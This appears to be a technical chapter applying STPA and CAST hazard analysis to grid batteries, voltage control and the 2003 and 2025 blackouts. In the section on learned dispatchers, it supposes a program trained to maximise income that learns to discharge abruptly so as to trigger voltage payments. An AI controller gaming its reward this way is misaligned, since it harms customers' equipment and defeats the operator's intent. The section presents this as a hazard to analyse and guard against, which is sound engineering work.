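Distributed energy resources are small power sources, batteries and flexible loads connected to local electricity networks, such as rooftop solar panels, home batteries and electric cars. In a traditional grid, one control room controls a limited number of large power stations, and power flows one way, towards the customers. Distributed resources belong to many households and companies, and much of the equipment is outside the network operator's control. Mujtaba and Burmester list voltage rise, frequency fluctuations and power flowing in both directions among the problems this causes in *Analysis of virtual power plant performance for voltage stability in distribution networks*.

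On the battery's network, the list of controllers might grow to this:

| Controller | Who runs it | What it controls | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap changer | Network operator | The transformer's output voltage | Voltage at one or two points |
| Solar inverters | Households | Power fed into the network | Voltage at the house |
| Battery program | Battery's owner | Charging and discharging | Price, stored energy, transformer load |
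| Car-charging app | Charging company | Where and when cars charge | Prices, free chargers |
| Virtual power plant | A company with contracts for many small devices | Those devices | Their combined output |

A tap changer alters a transformer's voltage in steps while the transformer is running. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the network uses.

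All five act on the same wires, but none receives another's commands. Each can detect the others only through their effect on a voltage or a load, and some effects are hidden. Solar panels hide demand from the transformer's meter, as the battery's afternoon sales did. If the panels are supplying 2 MW of the customers' 3 MW when clouds arrive, the load on the transformer triples without warning.

Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Power Plant Architecture and Resilient Design*, describe virtual power plants as a way to combine small resources to provide services that central power stations used to provide. A virtual power plant adds a level to the control diagram without removing any. A home battery may then be expected to provide backup power for the household, energy for the virtual power plant to sell, and steady voltage for the network operator. Published STPA studies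 have mostly analyzed one part of this system at a time.

### Voltage on a low-voltage network

*Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2020), from the Austrian Institute of Technology, studies a network with three control loops that are all meant to keep its voltage in range. In the first, a tap changer adjusts the voltage at the substation. In the second, the substation can signal the energy management systems in buildings to feed in less power. In the third, solar inverters adjust their reactive power, which flows back and forth between the network and equipment such as motors without doing lasting work. An inverter raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it consumes reactive power.

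The losses are damage to equipment, interrupted supply, loss of service, financial loss and an unstable grid. Smith and colleagues connect them to five hazards:

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| The network cannot take the power fed into it, and the voltage is too high | Equipment damage, instability |
| The network cannot meet local demand, and the voltage is too low | Interrupted supply, loss of service |
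| The voltage oscillates | Equipment damage, instability |
| The service runs suboptimally | Financial loss |
| Nobody can control the network | Equipment damage, interrupted supply, loss of service |

The first three are system states that a meter could detect. By the handbook's standards, the fourth is too vague to analyse and the fifth is closer to a cause than a hazard.

The study then examines the solar inverters, which have five possible commands, and finds a hazard linked to each. Supplying reactive power, at the maximum or a lower setting, can push the voltage too high. So can failing to consume it, again at either setting. The three middle commands (supply, neutral and consume) can cause oscillations if they come too late. These are highlights from a longer analysis in an earlier project, and they do not cover low voltage, although an inverter that consumes reactive power when the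 voltage is already low would lower it further.

The late commands are the most interesting result, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows why they cause oscillation. Suppose the voltage would be 250 V without any correction, and the inverter lowers it by 1 V for every volt that its reading exceeds 230 V. If readings arrive at once, the voltage V settles where

V = 250 − (V − 230), so V = 240

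Now suppose each reading arrives one step late. The inverter reads 250 V and lowers the voltage by 20 V, to 230 V. At the next step it reads 230 V and stops correcting, so the voltage returns to 250 V, and this repeats for as long as the delay lasts. If the inverter corrected half as much for each reading, the swings would shrink at every step and the voltage would settle at about 243 V.

Smith and colleagues traced the late commands to delays between the sensors and the building's controller, and to sensors or controllers that work badly. Following STPA-SafeSec, a variant of STPA that covers cyberattacks as well as accidents, they then asked which equipment carries the readings. If the readings travel over a wireless home network, an undersized network or someone jamming the signal could delay them.

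Analysis alone could not tell them how bad the oscillations would be, so they turned the loss scenario into an experiment. They used the Holistic Test Description, a set of templates from a European research project for planning tests of power systems. The templates move from a general test case to a test specification, and then to an experiment specification for a particular laboratory or simulator. Their test specification runs as follows:

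1. Start with the network at 230 V, give or take 10%, with the buildings feeding in power and no delay.
2. Delay the voltage readings that reach one or more building controllers, for example by 100 milliseconds or by one second.
3. Change the voltage, perhaps by raising a building's load, until the inverter ought to change its setting.
4. Measure the voltage at every load and look for oscillations.
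5. Repeat with other buildings and with more of them at once.

The hazard analysis supplied nearly everything in this list, including the quantity to vary and the measurement to take, which helps engineers who have limited time in a laboratory. But the paper gives no results from the experiment, so we cannot tell from it whether a delay of 100 milliseconds matters. The specification also holds the inverter's rule fixed, although in the calculation above the strength of the rule decides whether the swings die out. It varies nothing in the other two loops either, although Smith and colleagues say the severity depends partly on the state of the other controllers.

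### Safety systems that interfere inside a battery plant

*Grid-scale Energy Storage Hazard Analysis & Design Objectives for System Safety* (Rosewater, Lamb and colleagues, 2020), a study for the utility Arizona Public Service, analyses a single hypothetical lithium-ion plant of 2 MW and 8 MWh, drawing on confidential details of a real system. Several of the researchers work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The study focuses mainly on thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can cool, gives off flammable gas and may trigger the same process in neighbouring cells.

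The analysis uses two control diagrams. One covers people, from the public utility commission and the utility's managers to firefighters and the company that assembles the plant. The other covers the equipment. The diagrams yielded six loss scenarios. Four concern buying the plant, designing it, fighting a fire in it and recovering afterwards, and two concern its automatic systems.

In the first automation scenario, a few cells overheat without producing enough smoke to trigger the detector. By the time it responds, more cells are in runaway. The fire suppression system puts out the flames, which had been burning off the gas, so the gas accumulates. The ventilation system starts in order to clear it. If the air outside is hot, the ventilation warms the remaining cells and feeds oxygen to any open flame. More cells then go into runaway, and they may produce gas faster than the fans can remove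 it. Suppression, ventilation and the measures against spreading runaway serve different goals, and each can work properly while making another less effective.

The other scenario is a shutdown during a fire. Disconnecting the battery protects maintenance workers from dangerous voltages, but in a fire it leaves energy in the cells that can feed the reaction. It also switches the sensors to backup power, and once that runs out, neither the firefighters nor the utility can tell what is happening inside.

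The study produced 17 numbered design objectives, some of which are alternatives to each other. One is a display outside the plant that shows firefighters the temperatures, the share of cells that have vented, any dangerous gas, and what the automatic systems have already done. Another is that, even without active cooling, the heat of one failing cell cannot push its neighbours past their safe temperature. Several others cite existing fire and battery standards, which engineers could have followed without an STPA. The display draws more on the method, because it comes from treating firefighters as controllers who have no feedback.

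Utilities can copy the objectives into their requests for proposals. Rosewater and colleagues acknowledge, however, that available products may not meet all of the objectives and that meeting them may cost too much. They did not build or test a plant.

The numbers of unsafe control actions in these studies are hard to compare because the studies define control actions differently. Rosewater and colleagues count any physical or digital signal, including a temperature reading and the heat that passes from one cell to the next, and their table has at least 95 rows. *Large-scale energy storage system*, a safety assessment of grid storage, likewise lists a missing smoke alert and an inaccurate temperature reading as unsafe control actions. In the handbook's terms, both are feedback problems and belong in step 4. Listing them in step 3 makes analysts consider every sensor, but "the detector gives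 no alert" does not specify who should then have done what. Given these differences in counting, the Austrian study's list of only five hazardous commands is not a sign of a less thorough analysis.

*Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage* (Rosewater and Williams, 2015) concludes that STPA may be more cost-effective for these systems than estimating accident probabilities. *Energy Storage for Large Scale/Utility Renewable Energy System* applies a hybrid version of STPA to a solar plant and its battery, with Malaysian policy in mind, and covers management and legislation as well as technical hazards.

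The losses in the Arizona study are fire, explosion, injury and plant outage. A plant that works perfectly but discharges at a bad time for the network violates none of the study's safety constraints. The Austrian study analyses the network but not a battery that follows the market. An analyst who relied on either study alone would therefore miss a conflict between the two kinds of controller.

### Two correct controllers on one network

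Suppose the battery's network also has solar panels and a tap changer. Customers' voltage has to stay between 207 and 253 V, and each megawatt drawn along the line lowers the voltage at its far end by 6 V. Each megawatt sent back raises it by the same amount. On a sunny day, customers use 1.5 MW and the panels produce 2.5 MW. With the battery charging at 2 MW, the line draws:

1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1 MW

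With the battery discharging at 2 MW, the figure is:

1.5 − 2 − 2.5 = −3 MW

The network is now sending 3 MW back through the transformer, which is within its 4 MW limit.

The tap changer is set to return the voltage at the far end to 230 V whenever it drifts. It waits a minute before each move to avoid wear from responding to brief changes. The battery is set to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and can switch between the two within seconds.

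| | Transformer output | Far end while the battery charges | Far end while it discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tap changer | 230 V | 224 V | 248 V |
| Tap changer has adjusted to charging | 236 V | 230 V | **254 V** |
| Tap changer has adjusted to discharging | 212 V | **206 V** | 230 V |

Without a tap changer, the battery can charge or discharge at any time without breaking the voltage limits. The tap changer is also safe without the battery, since the worst sudden change is then the loss of all the solar power, which lowers the voltage at the far end by 15 V, to 215 V. Together they break both the upper and lower limits. The tap changer raises the voltage to compensate for the charging, and when the price jumps, this compensation and the battery's discharge both raise the voltage.

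A breach of 1 V for a minute would probably do no damage. But the size of the breach depends on the size of the switch, because the tap changer always starts from 230 V. A second battery of 0.5 MW that follows the same price makes the switch 5 MW instead of 4 MW, and the far end reaches:

230 + 5 × 6 = 260 V

The monitor from the earlier sections would not help. It checks stored energy, and on a sunny afternoon there may be plenty.

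An analyst finds this hazard in step 3 only if the context of the battery's command includes the state of the other controller. The unsafe control action is "the program changes the battery's power by more than 3.8 MW before the tap changer has adjusted to the previous change". The 3.8 MW limit is the 23 V of room divided by 6 V per megawatt. The analyst also needs to add damage to customers' appliances to the list of losses.

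The simplest remedy is for the battery to stop charging, wait a few minutes, and then start to discharge. Each step then changes the power by 2 MW and the voltage by 12 V, and the owner loses a few minutes of sales. The operator could instead send the battery's schedule to the tap changer so that it can move in advance. Either way, someone must be responsible for how the battery and tap changer work together. No controller in the table above has that responsibility, and the battery's owner has no reason to know how long the tap changer waits.

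Small devices can cause the same 24 V swing if enough of them respond to the same price, as with four hundred 5 kW home batteries, which add up to 2 MW. Each battery contributes 0.06 V, so no limit on a single battery would prevent the swing. The constraint has to apply to the group, for example by having each battery wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it switches.

A virtual power plant could enforce such a constraint, since it commands the whole group, but designers must then decide what each device should do when the commands stop. Gkoktsis and Peters (2024) studied a solar plant connected to a virtual power plant. Their extension of STPA traces each unsafe control action to a malfunction or a malicious act, and they use the results to derive a "Cyber Safe Position", a way of configuring and running the plant that remains resilient. A position that suits one plant may not suit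 many plants at once. A small solar plant that loses contact can safely stop, but if 500 plants of 0.2 MW lose contact with the same company and all stop at once, the grid loses 100 MW.

Electric cars add load to the grid at locations that software chooses. In *Hazard Analysis for Decentralized Charging Management of Electric Vehicles*, Karatzas, Farmakis and colleagues applied STPA to an application that finds charging points, picks the best station, and handles the charging and payment, to explore what the method could offer for such a system. For the network, the main concern is the choice of station. If an app sends ten cars to a cheap station with 50 kW chargers, it adds 0.5 MW to one transformer, which is the entire margin in the battery's monitor.

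### Adding a forecast or a learned dispatcher

None of these studies sets out to analyse a learned controller. The inverters in the Austrian case follow a fixed rule that ties reactive power to voltage, and the controller in the Arizona study uses programmed models and thresholds. The closest case to one is an electricity demand-management system that includes a load forecaster. An expert team found six unsafe forms of a single command in that system. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reused the case to test ChatGPT.

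A forecasting model belongs in the control diagram even if it issues no commands. If 400 home batteries buy their price forecasts from one supplier, a single wrong forecast makes them all charge or discharge at the wrong time. An analyst should therefore draw the forecaster once, with arrows to every device that uses it, because drawing it separately inside each battery would hide the connection.

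A learned dispatcher, a program trained to decide when the devices charge and discharge, also depends on how its training simulator represents the network's other controllers. Suppose the program learned to pause for two minutes between charging and discharging because that was long enough for the simulated tap changer to respond. If the operator later sets the real tap changer to wait three minutes, to reduce wear, the program switches too early and the 24 V swing returns, even if demand, prices and weather still match the training data. The supplier therefore needs to know about changes to the operator's settings as well as changes in customers' demand.

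Payments can also create an unintended conflict. Suppose the operator pays the battery's owner to stop discharging whenever the voltage at the far end goes above 253 V. A program trained to maximise income may learn to discharge abruptly on sunny days, because that raises the voltage and triggers the payment. The unsafe control action in step 3 is the same as before, but its cause in step 4 is now the reward, which a better meter would not fix.

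Engineers could look for such behaviour with a test like the one Smith and colleagues specified. They would vary the forecast error or the tap changer's waiting time, instead of the delay in the readings, and record the voltage at every load. The test network would need a working tap changer as well as the battery, since neither breaks the limits alone.

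## Reading blackout investigations as failures of control

Engineers can test a network for conflicts between its controllers before a failure. After a blackout, investigators have records of what the controllers did, and they can use CAST to decide the order in which to read them. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST and STAMP among four systems methods that researchers have used widely since the turn of the century to analyse accidents.

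### How a CAST analysis works

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an accident analysis into five steps. They are easiest to follow using the blackout in the battery example, where the program sold 3.8 MWh before the evening peak and the battery ran out at 6:12.

1. Define the loss and the hazard. Customers lost power because the transformer carried more than 4 MW. Investigators also list the events in order, without explaining them yet, and write down the questions each one raises, such as why nobody stopped the afternoon sales.
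2. Draw the control structure as it was that day. It includes the battery's owner, the network operator and the regulator, and it shows the feedback people really received, even where a procedure promised more.
3. Examine each controller in turn. Investigators record its responsibilities, the commands it gave or withheld, what it believed about the system, and why its actions seemed right at the time.
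4. Look for faults that run across the whole structure, such as poor coordination, lost information, cost pressure or a change nobody reviewed. Here, nobody had told the owner that the network depended on the battery.
5. Recommend changes, give each one to somebody with the authority to make it, and decide how to check later that it works.

The third step provides most of the protection against hindsight. Anyone who knows that the battery was empty at 6:12 will see the four o'clock sales as an obvious warning, but the control room staff saw a transformer carrying 1 MW, a quarter of its limit. To say the staff should have checked the battery is to judge them by what became known later, so a CAST investigator instead describes what the display showed, what the staff had been told and what else they were doing. In one study on MIT's list, which analyses a hospital laboratory error, the investigators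 describe their aim as finding out why actions that proved unsafe had seemed reasonable. If an action still makes no sense, they assume that some context is missing and keep asking.

This protection is only partial, because investigators still know which of the day's thousands of readings turned out to matter, and that affects what they ask about. It helps to count how often the same signal appeared without a loss. For example, staff who had seen a low transformer load on 40 uneventful afternoons had good reason to ignore it on the 41st.

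The official investigators of the two blackouts described here did not use CAST. This section interprets their findings as failures of control, but these interpretations are not published CAST analyses and lack the interviews that a CAST analysis would need.

### North America, 14 August 2003

Shortly after four in the afternoon, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The blackout interrupted 61,800 MW of demand. The two governments set up the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate, and it published its final report in April 2004.

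The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was responsible for monitoring several utilities' networks and warning them of problems.

| Time (Eastern Daylight Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | MISO's state estimator starts to give unusable results |
| 1:31 p.m. | A 597 MW generating unit at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shuts down |
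| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls |
| 3:05 p.m. | A 345 kV line carrying 44% of its rated load touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 p.m. | A second line, at 88%, does the same |
| 3:41 p.m. | A third line, at 93%, does the same |
| 4:05:57 p.m. | A fourth 345 kV line disconnects under overload, and the cascade begins |
| 4:13 p.m. | The cascade is largely over, with more than 500 generating units shut down |

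Grid operators try to keep the network able to survive the loss of any one line or power station. The hazard in this case is a network that can no longer do so. The Task Force judged that the Ohio system was still in a safe state just before 3:05 p.m., which left an hour when somebody could have acted.

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to pick out important changes among thousands of readings. The alarm program gave no sign that it had stopped, so their screens looked as if nothing was wrong. Measurements kept arriving, although some displays later took up to 59 seconds to refresh. At 2:32 p.m. a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a shared line that had disconnected and reconnected itself five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, but its operators did not realise that the alarms had failed until about 3:42 p.m., when three major lines were already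 out.

The company's computer staff knew more about the fault than the operators did. They received automatic messages when the main alarm server failed and again when its backup failed. They restarted the equipment at 3:08 p.m. and assumed the problem was solved, without asking the control room whether the alarms had come back. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no procedure for testing such tools after a repair, or for making sure that operators knew whether the tools were working.

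MISO had a different fault, in its state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across a network into one consistent picture of its flows and voltages. The program lacked the information that a line in Indiana was out of service, so its results did not match the measurements. An analyst corrected this but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on. When a colleague noticed, the estimator failed again because it also lacked the information that a line in southern Ohio was disconnected. It was fully working again at 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade.

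All three groups therefore believed that things were normal or under repair, and the equipment that should have corrected them had stopped working. The Task Force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected would have averted the cascade, but deliberately blacking out part of a city is hard to justify when the screens look normal.

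The coordination faults were just as serious. MISO and PJM, the neighbouring region's coordinator, had no joint procedure for responding when one saw a problem in the other's area near their shared border.

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: poor understanding of the Ohio system's weaknesses, inadequate awareness of its condition on the day, failure to cut back trees, and inadequate support from the coordinators. The first of its 46 recommendations was to make the industry's voluntary reliability rules mandatory, with penalties, and the US Congress provided for that in 2005. Others covered tree clearance, operator training and better real-time tools.

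The Task Force had already looked beyond the operators to company procedures, coordinators and regulation, so a control reading adds less here than it otherwise would. The control reading's main contribution is to treat the computer staff as controllers of the operators' feedback, who measured only whether the servers were running. The resulting safety constraint, which doesn't depend on one company's software, is that an alarm system must show when it last checked the network and must warn operators by a separate route if it stops checking.

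Leveson separates three levels of causes: the events themselves, the conditions that produced them, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed. She argues that fixing the third level prevents the widest range of losses. Replacing the alarm program would have addressed only the second level. The voluntary rules belong to the third, as does a company's practice of repairing its monitoring tools without telling the people who depend on them.

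### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel's two leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary that the blackout had not affected, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel's final report, published on 20 March 2026, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessively high voltage.

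This sequence of events comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Power swung back and forth across the network at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, as their common protocol required. These steps also reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded high-voltage lines tend to raise the voltage.

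From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and the voltage climbed further. The plants' protective equipment then began to disconnect them:

- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada took 355 MW with it.
- At 12:33:16, two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW.
- From 12:33:17, plants in Segovia, Huelva, Seville and other provinces lost another 928 MW.

The grid lost 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had opened. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal lost all 5,900 MW.

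Losing generation usually lowers a grid's frequency. Here it also raised the voltage, because many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced:

reactive power absorbed = k × power produced

At an illustrative power factor of 0.98, k is about 0.2, so a plant that cuts its output by 500 MW absorbs about 100 Mvar less reactive power. The voltage rises, but the plant does not respond because its rule does not include voltage. A plant that regulates voltage would absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose.

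Drawing the control structure shows how few controllers had the ability, the duty and the information to hold the voltage down:

| Controller | Means of lowering the voltage | Duty | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, nuclear and large hydro plants | Absorb reactive power | Yes, but with no rule on how quickly to respond and no financial consequence for falling short | Voltage at the plant |
| Most wind and solar plants | Absorb reactive power, in a fixed ratio to output | Only to keep the ratio | Their own output |
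| Rooftop solar panels | None | None | Voltage at the house, used only to disconnect |
| Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator | Schedule plants, switch lines, connect reactors | Yes | Grid voltages, but no live view of the reactive power missing |

According to pv magazine, the last feedback problem was that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied. Staff switched the reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected. Minutes earlier, they had disconnected some of it because the swings had also pushed the voltage too low.

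#### Why the actions seemed reasonable

The operators had just stopped two dangerous swings by following an agreed procedure. At 12:32 the voltages had settled below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe, and Spain allowed up to 435 kV, so the readings did not indicate an emergency. But Spanish rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so power stations could already be disconnecting when the grid was at the top of its permitted range.

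The Granada transformer shows that the grid's own voltage reading could be misleading. According to Modern Power Systems, the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, an acceptable value, when the transformer disconnected. The control room was acting on that voltage, while the plant's protective equipment was measuring the 220 kV side, where the power plants connect.

Planning the day before also had a weakness. A committee set up by the Spanish government found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal units to control voltage on 28 April, two of them in the south-west. One of those two broke down at 7:47 p.m. on the 27th. At 8:36 p.m. the operator arranged to keep another unit running for voltage control in Andalusia, but only from midnight until two in the morning. The committee doesn't explain why the midday hours seemed safe without a replacement, and a CAST investigator would ask the planners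 about this.

The operator's planning may be part of the answer. When Red Eléctrica (2025) presented its report that June, it said its daily calculations always assumed that every generator met its obligations. The expert panel found that several large generators fell short of a rule requiring them to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time. The planners' process model therefore overstated how well the plants performed, and it went uncorrected because there was no live measurement of the gap.

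The number of suitable plants is also in dispute. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, counted fewer large generators with voltage control online than on any day in recent years. Red Eléctrica (2025), responding to the panel's factual report in October, pointed out that more than 40 conventional units with a duty to control voltage were running between noon and one o'clock. Both can be true, because Red Eléctrica's count includes any hydro or thermal unit above 30 MW. Neither count measures how much reactive power these units were absorbing, which matters more.

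#### What the panel concluded, and what a control reading adds

The panel found no single root cause. Its diagram of causes links the fixed ratio at wind and solar plants, the weak response of conventional plants, manually operated reactors, narrow voltage margins and badly set protective equipment. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, stresses that the collapse was not caused by too much renewable energy or too little inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators). The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

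Most of the panel's recommendations close a gap in the table. Wind and solar plants should respond to voltage, reactors should switch automatically, and operators should see how much reactive power they have in reserve. Enlit adds that alarm settings should account for rapid rises in voltage. Spain should keep to the 420 kV limit, and grid operators should check generators' protective settings. The law had not allowed renewable plants to take part in voltage control, but Spain had already revised its operating procedure on 12 June 2025 to permit it, according to industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy.

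The panel concentrated on technical causes, so a control reading adds most about rules and responsibilities. The operator had to keep the voltage in range, but it depended on generators over which it had little authority, because they faced no penalty for missing the 75% target. The regulator could have changed that, but it would have needed to know how often generators missed the target. The panel does urge regulators to monitor whether their rules work and to use penalties. An analyst using CAST would also ask who knew before the blackout how often generators missed the target, and why that knowledge did not lead anyone to change the rule.

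The analysis would also examine the conflict between two of the operator's own tasks, damping the swings and limiting the voltage. These called for opposite changes to the network, much as the battery's discharge and the tap changer's correction did. The unsafe control action is "operators reduce exports and reconnect lines when the remaining reactive power cannot hold the voltage that results". The resulting constraint is to check the reactive reserve before applying the protocol, and to reconnect reactors as soon as the low-voltage swings end. This is an interpretation, and engineers would have to test the constraint in simulation because a delay in damping the swings could have caused a different accident.

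The automatic emergency plans disconnect customers when generation is short and frequency falls. They worked as designed on 28 April, but their commands did not suit the hazard, which was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage, and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

A speaker before a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, said that high voltage had caused plants to disconnect on 22 April, six days before the blackout, and that some of the same plants disconnected again in its first seconds. The earlier disconnections are easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight, because the companies that the government committee consulted also mentioned unstable voltages on 31 January, 19 March and 24 April, none of which ended in a blackout. The panel recommends a routine check after every unexpected disconnection,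 so that nobody has to guess which episodes matter.

Much of the public argument has been about fault. Red Eléctrica (2026) takes the final report as proof that no cause was attributable to it, and notes that the panel did not list the company's scheduling of generation among the causes. pv magazine reads the same report as spreading responsibility across the operator, the generators and the regulations. The panel itself declined to assign liability. CAST would not settle that argument either, but it would lead investigators to ask what would have shown the planners that the schedule was not enough, which is a more useful question.

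The fifth step of CAST is also missing. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and its mandate does not include checking whether anyone carries them out. If a grid operator installs automatic reactors but nobody checks generators' protective settings, a similar cascade could still start at a plant.

### Where a learned controller would have met the same feedback

Both blackouts involved ordinary software, equipment, rules and people, and machine learning caused neither. The records are still useful for anyone adding a learned controller to a grid, because they show which of the controller's inputs could have been wrong and for how long.

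In 2003 a learned dispatcher setting the output of power stations might have taken its picture of the network from MISO's state estimator. An invented example shows the danger. Three identical lines share 1,500 MW equally, and each can carry 700 MW. When one disconnects, the other two carry:

1,500 MW ÷ 2 = 750 MW

That is 50 MW too much for each. A dispatcher that still has the old status of the lines calculates 500 MW for each of three lines, with 200 MW to spare on each, and may approve another 600 MW of transfers. The real lines would then carry:

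(1,500 + 600) MW ÷ 2 = 1,050 MW

A run-time monitor that relied on the same estimator would also approve the command. MISO's estimator was wrong or out of service for most of the time between 12:15 and 4:04 p.m.

At FirstEnergy, the result would have depended on the program's input. A program that read the line measurements directly would have avoided the alarm fault and could have detected the rising loads. One that took the alarms as its input would have received none. Because periods without alarms in its training data would nearly always have been periods without trouble, it would probably have continued as if nothing were wrong.

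In Spain, a demand forecaster would have had a different problem. During the final rise in voltage, the net load on local networks grew by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels were disconnecting themselves. The grid operator could not observe most of those panels. To a forecaster given only net load, the increase would have looked like customers switching things on. Its forecast might have been accurate for the next few minutes without showing that generators were dropping out.

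A learned dispatcher trained in a simulator could have made the same mistake as the planners. If the simulated power stations always absorbed the reactive power that the rules required, the dispatcher would learn to schedule too few of them, and testing in the same simulator would not expose the error. Retraining on real records would help it account for how generators actually perform, but those records contained no earlier cascade of this kind from continental Europe.

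An automatic controller could still have acted faster than the staff could. About a minute was left, and 42% of the reactors' capacity was unused. The panel proposes switching reactors automatically, using a simple rule based on measured voltage. A learned program would need the same measurements and switches. It could improve on the simple rule by predicting the voltage rise earlier, provided it received the voltage on the plants' side of the transformers as well as on the 400 kV grid.

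The constraint for such controllers concerns the age and origin of their information. Each reading should include the time of measurement, and the program should not be allowed to increase transfers when a line's status is too old to trust. On the battery's network, if a transformer meter has not reported for more than a few minutes, the monitor should treat its reading as unknown and reserve energy for the highest load it has been given to plan for.

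## Analysing safety and security together in industrial control systems

A transformer's meter can stop reporting because its power supply has died or because somebody is jamming its radio link. In both cases, the rule for old readings makes the monitor reserve energy for the highest load. Safety engineers and security staff have nonetheless mostly worked apart, with different vocabularies and methods, because safety engineers deal with accidents and security staff deal with attacks.

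### One scenario, two possible causes

Suppose the battery's reading of stored energy freezes at 3.2 MWh at half past four on a winter afternoon, when the monitor requires 3 MWh for the evening. Each five-minute sale at 2 MW uses 0.17 MWh and appears to leave 3.03 MWh, so the monitor approves one sale after another. An hour later the battery really holds:

3.2 MWh − 2 MW × 1 h = 1.2 MWh

It runs out at 7:12, and the transformer then has to carry all 5 MW.

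A software fault could have frozen the reading, or somebody could have tampered with it. The unsafe control action and the hazard are the same in both cases, and one constraint covers both. A separate meter must count the energy flowing in and out of the battery, and the monitor must use the lower of the two figures.

The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant around 2009, exploited the same part of the loop. It changed the machines' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the operators had no reason to step in. A broken display could have misled them in the same way.

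*SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) bases a hazard analysis on this overlap. It separates the effects of an error from its causes, and uses one set of effects for both faults and attacks. For the battery, an analyst would first ask what happens if the stored-energy reading is too high, late or missing, and then what could cause this.

The cause matters more when engineers choose a remedy. Say each of the two energy readings is wrong on one evening in 1,000, and the faults are independent. Both are then wrong on the same evening once in:

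1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 evenings

If both readings pass through one computer at the battery site, anyone who controls that computer can falsify both on the same evening, which makes the calculation meaningless. An attacker can also choose the coldest evening of the year. STPA handles the timing better than the shared computer, because it already assumes worst-case conditions but its control diagram does not show which readings share a computer.

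### What STPA-Sec changes in each step

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed an extension of STPA for security, called STPA-Sec. They wanted a team of security, operations and subject experts to ask what allowed a system to become vulnerable in the first place, and to treat the attacker as someone who exploits that state. The steps barely change:

| STPA step | Change in STPA-Sec | Battery example |
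|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Analysts look for vulnerabilities as well as hazards | The transformer carries more than 4 MW, as before |
| 2. Control structure | None | The same diagram |
| 3. Unsafe control actions | The same four types, now also read as insecure control actions | The program sells the evening's energy in the afternoon, as before |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Analysts add deliberate acts to the possible causes | Somebody has altered the stored-energy reading |

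In STPA-Sec, a "vulnerability" is a weakness of the whole system, corresponding to a hazard in a safety analysis. Security staff normally use the word for a flaw in a particular product, such as a login page that accepts a default password.

The order of work in STPA-Sec differs from ordinary security practice more than the table suggests. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compared seven established methods and found that six start from threats. With these methods, analysts list possible attackers and routes, often from a database of past attacks, and put a barrier on each route. This works well against known attacks, but a new kind of system has few past attacks to learn from. STPA-Sec starts from the service being protected, here the evening supply. Yu et al. compare the approach to reinforcing a castle's walls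 regardless of who the enemy is.

The battery example supports this argument, because the evening reserve limits the harm from a greedy program, a careless engineer, a dishonest employee or a foreign intruder, and nobody has to predict which it will be. But the argument has a limit, because how strong a defence needs to be depends on who might attack. A second meter protects against someone who can reach only the first, but not against someone who controls the computer that both meters report to. Young and Leveson present STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security work, and the shared computer is a good reason to keep both.

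Analysing safety and security together also exposes conflicts between them. Suppose the battery's computer rejects any order whose digital signature it cannot verify, which is sound security practice. One January evening the control room's signing certificate expires, so when staff order the battery to discharge at six o'clock, the computer rejects the order and the transformer overloads. An analyst who treats the signature check as a controller finds this problem in step 3, under commands that a controller fails to give or pass on. A sensible constraint would require the site, whenever it rejects an order, to alert the control room and switch to the fallback rule, under which the battery supplies whatever customers use above 4 MW.

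Anyone who can interrupt the control room's messages can also trigger the fallback at will, so engineers have to choose one that stays safe when someone triggers it on purpose, repeatedly, or at many sites at once.

The order of the two analyses may affect the results. Researchers who tried both orders on an autonomous boat found more safety risks when they did the security analysis first. This is only one case, but a plausible explanation is that someone looking for ways to mislead a controller will question readings that a safety engineer would trust.

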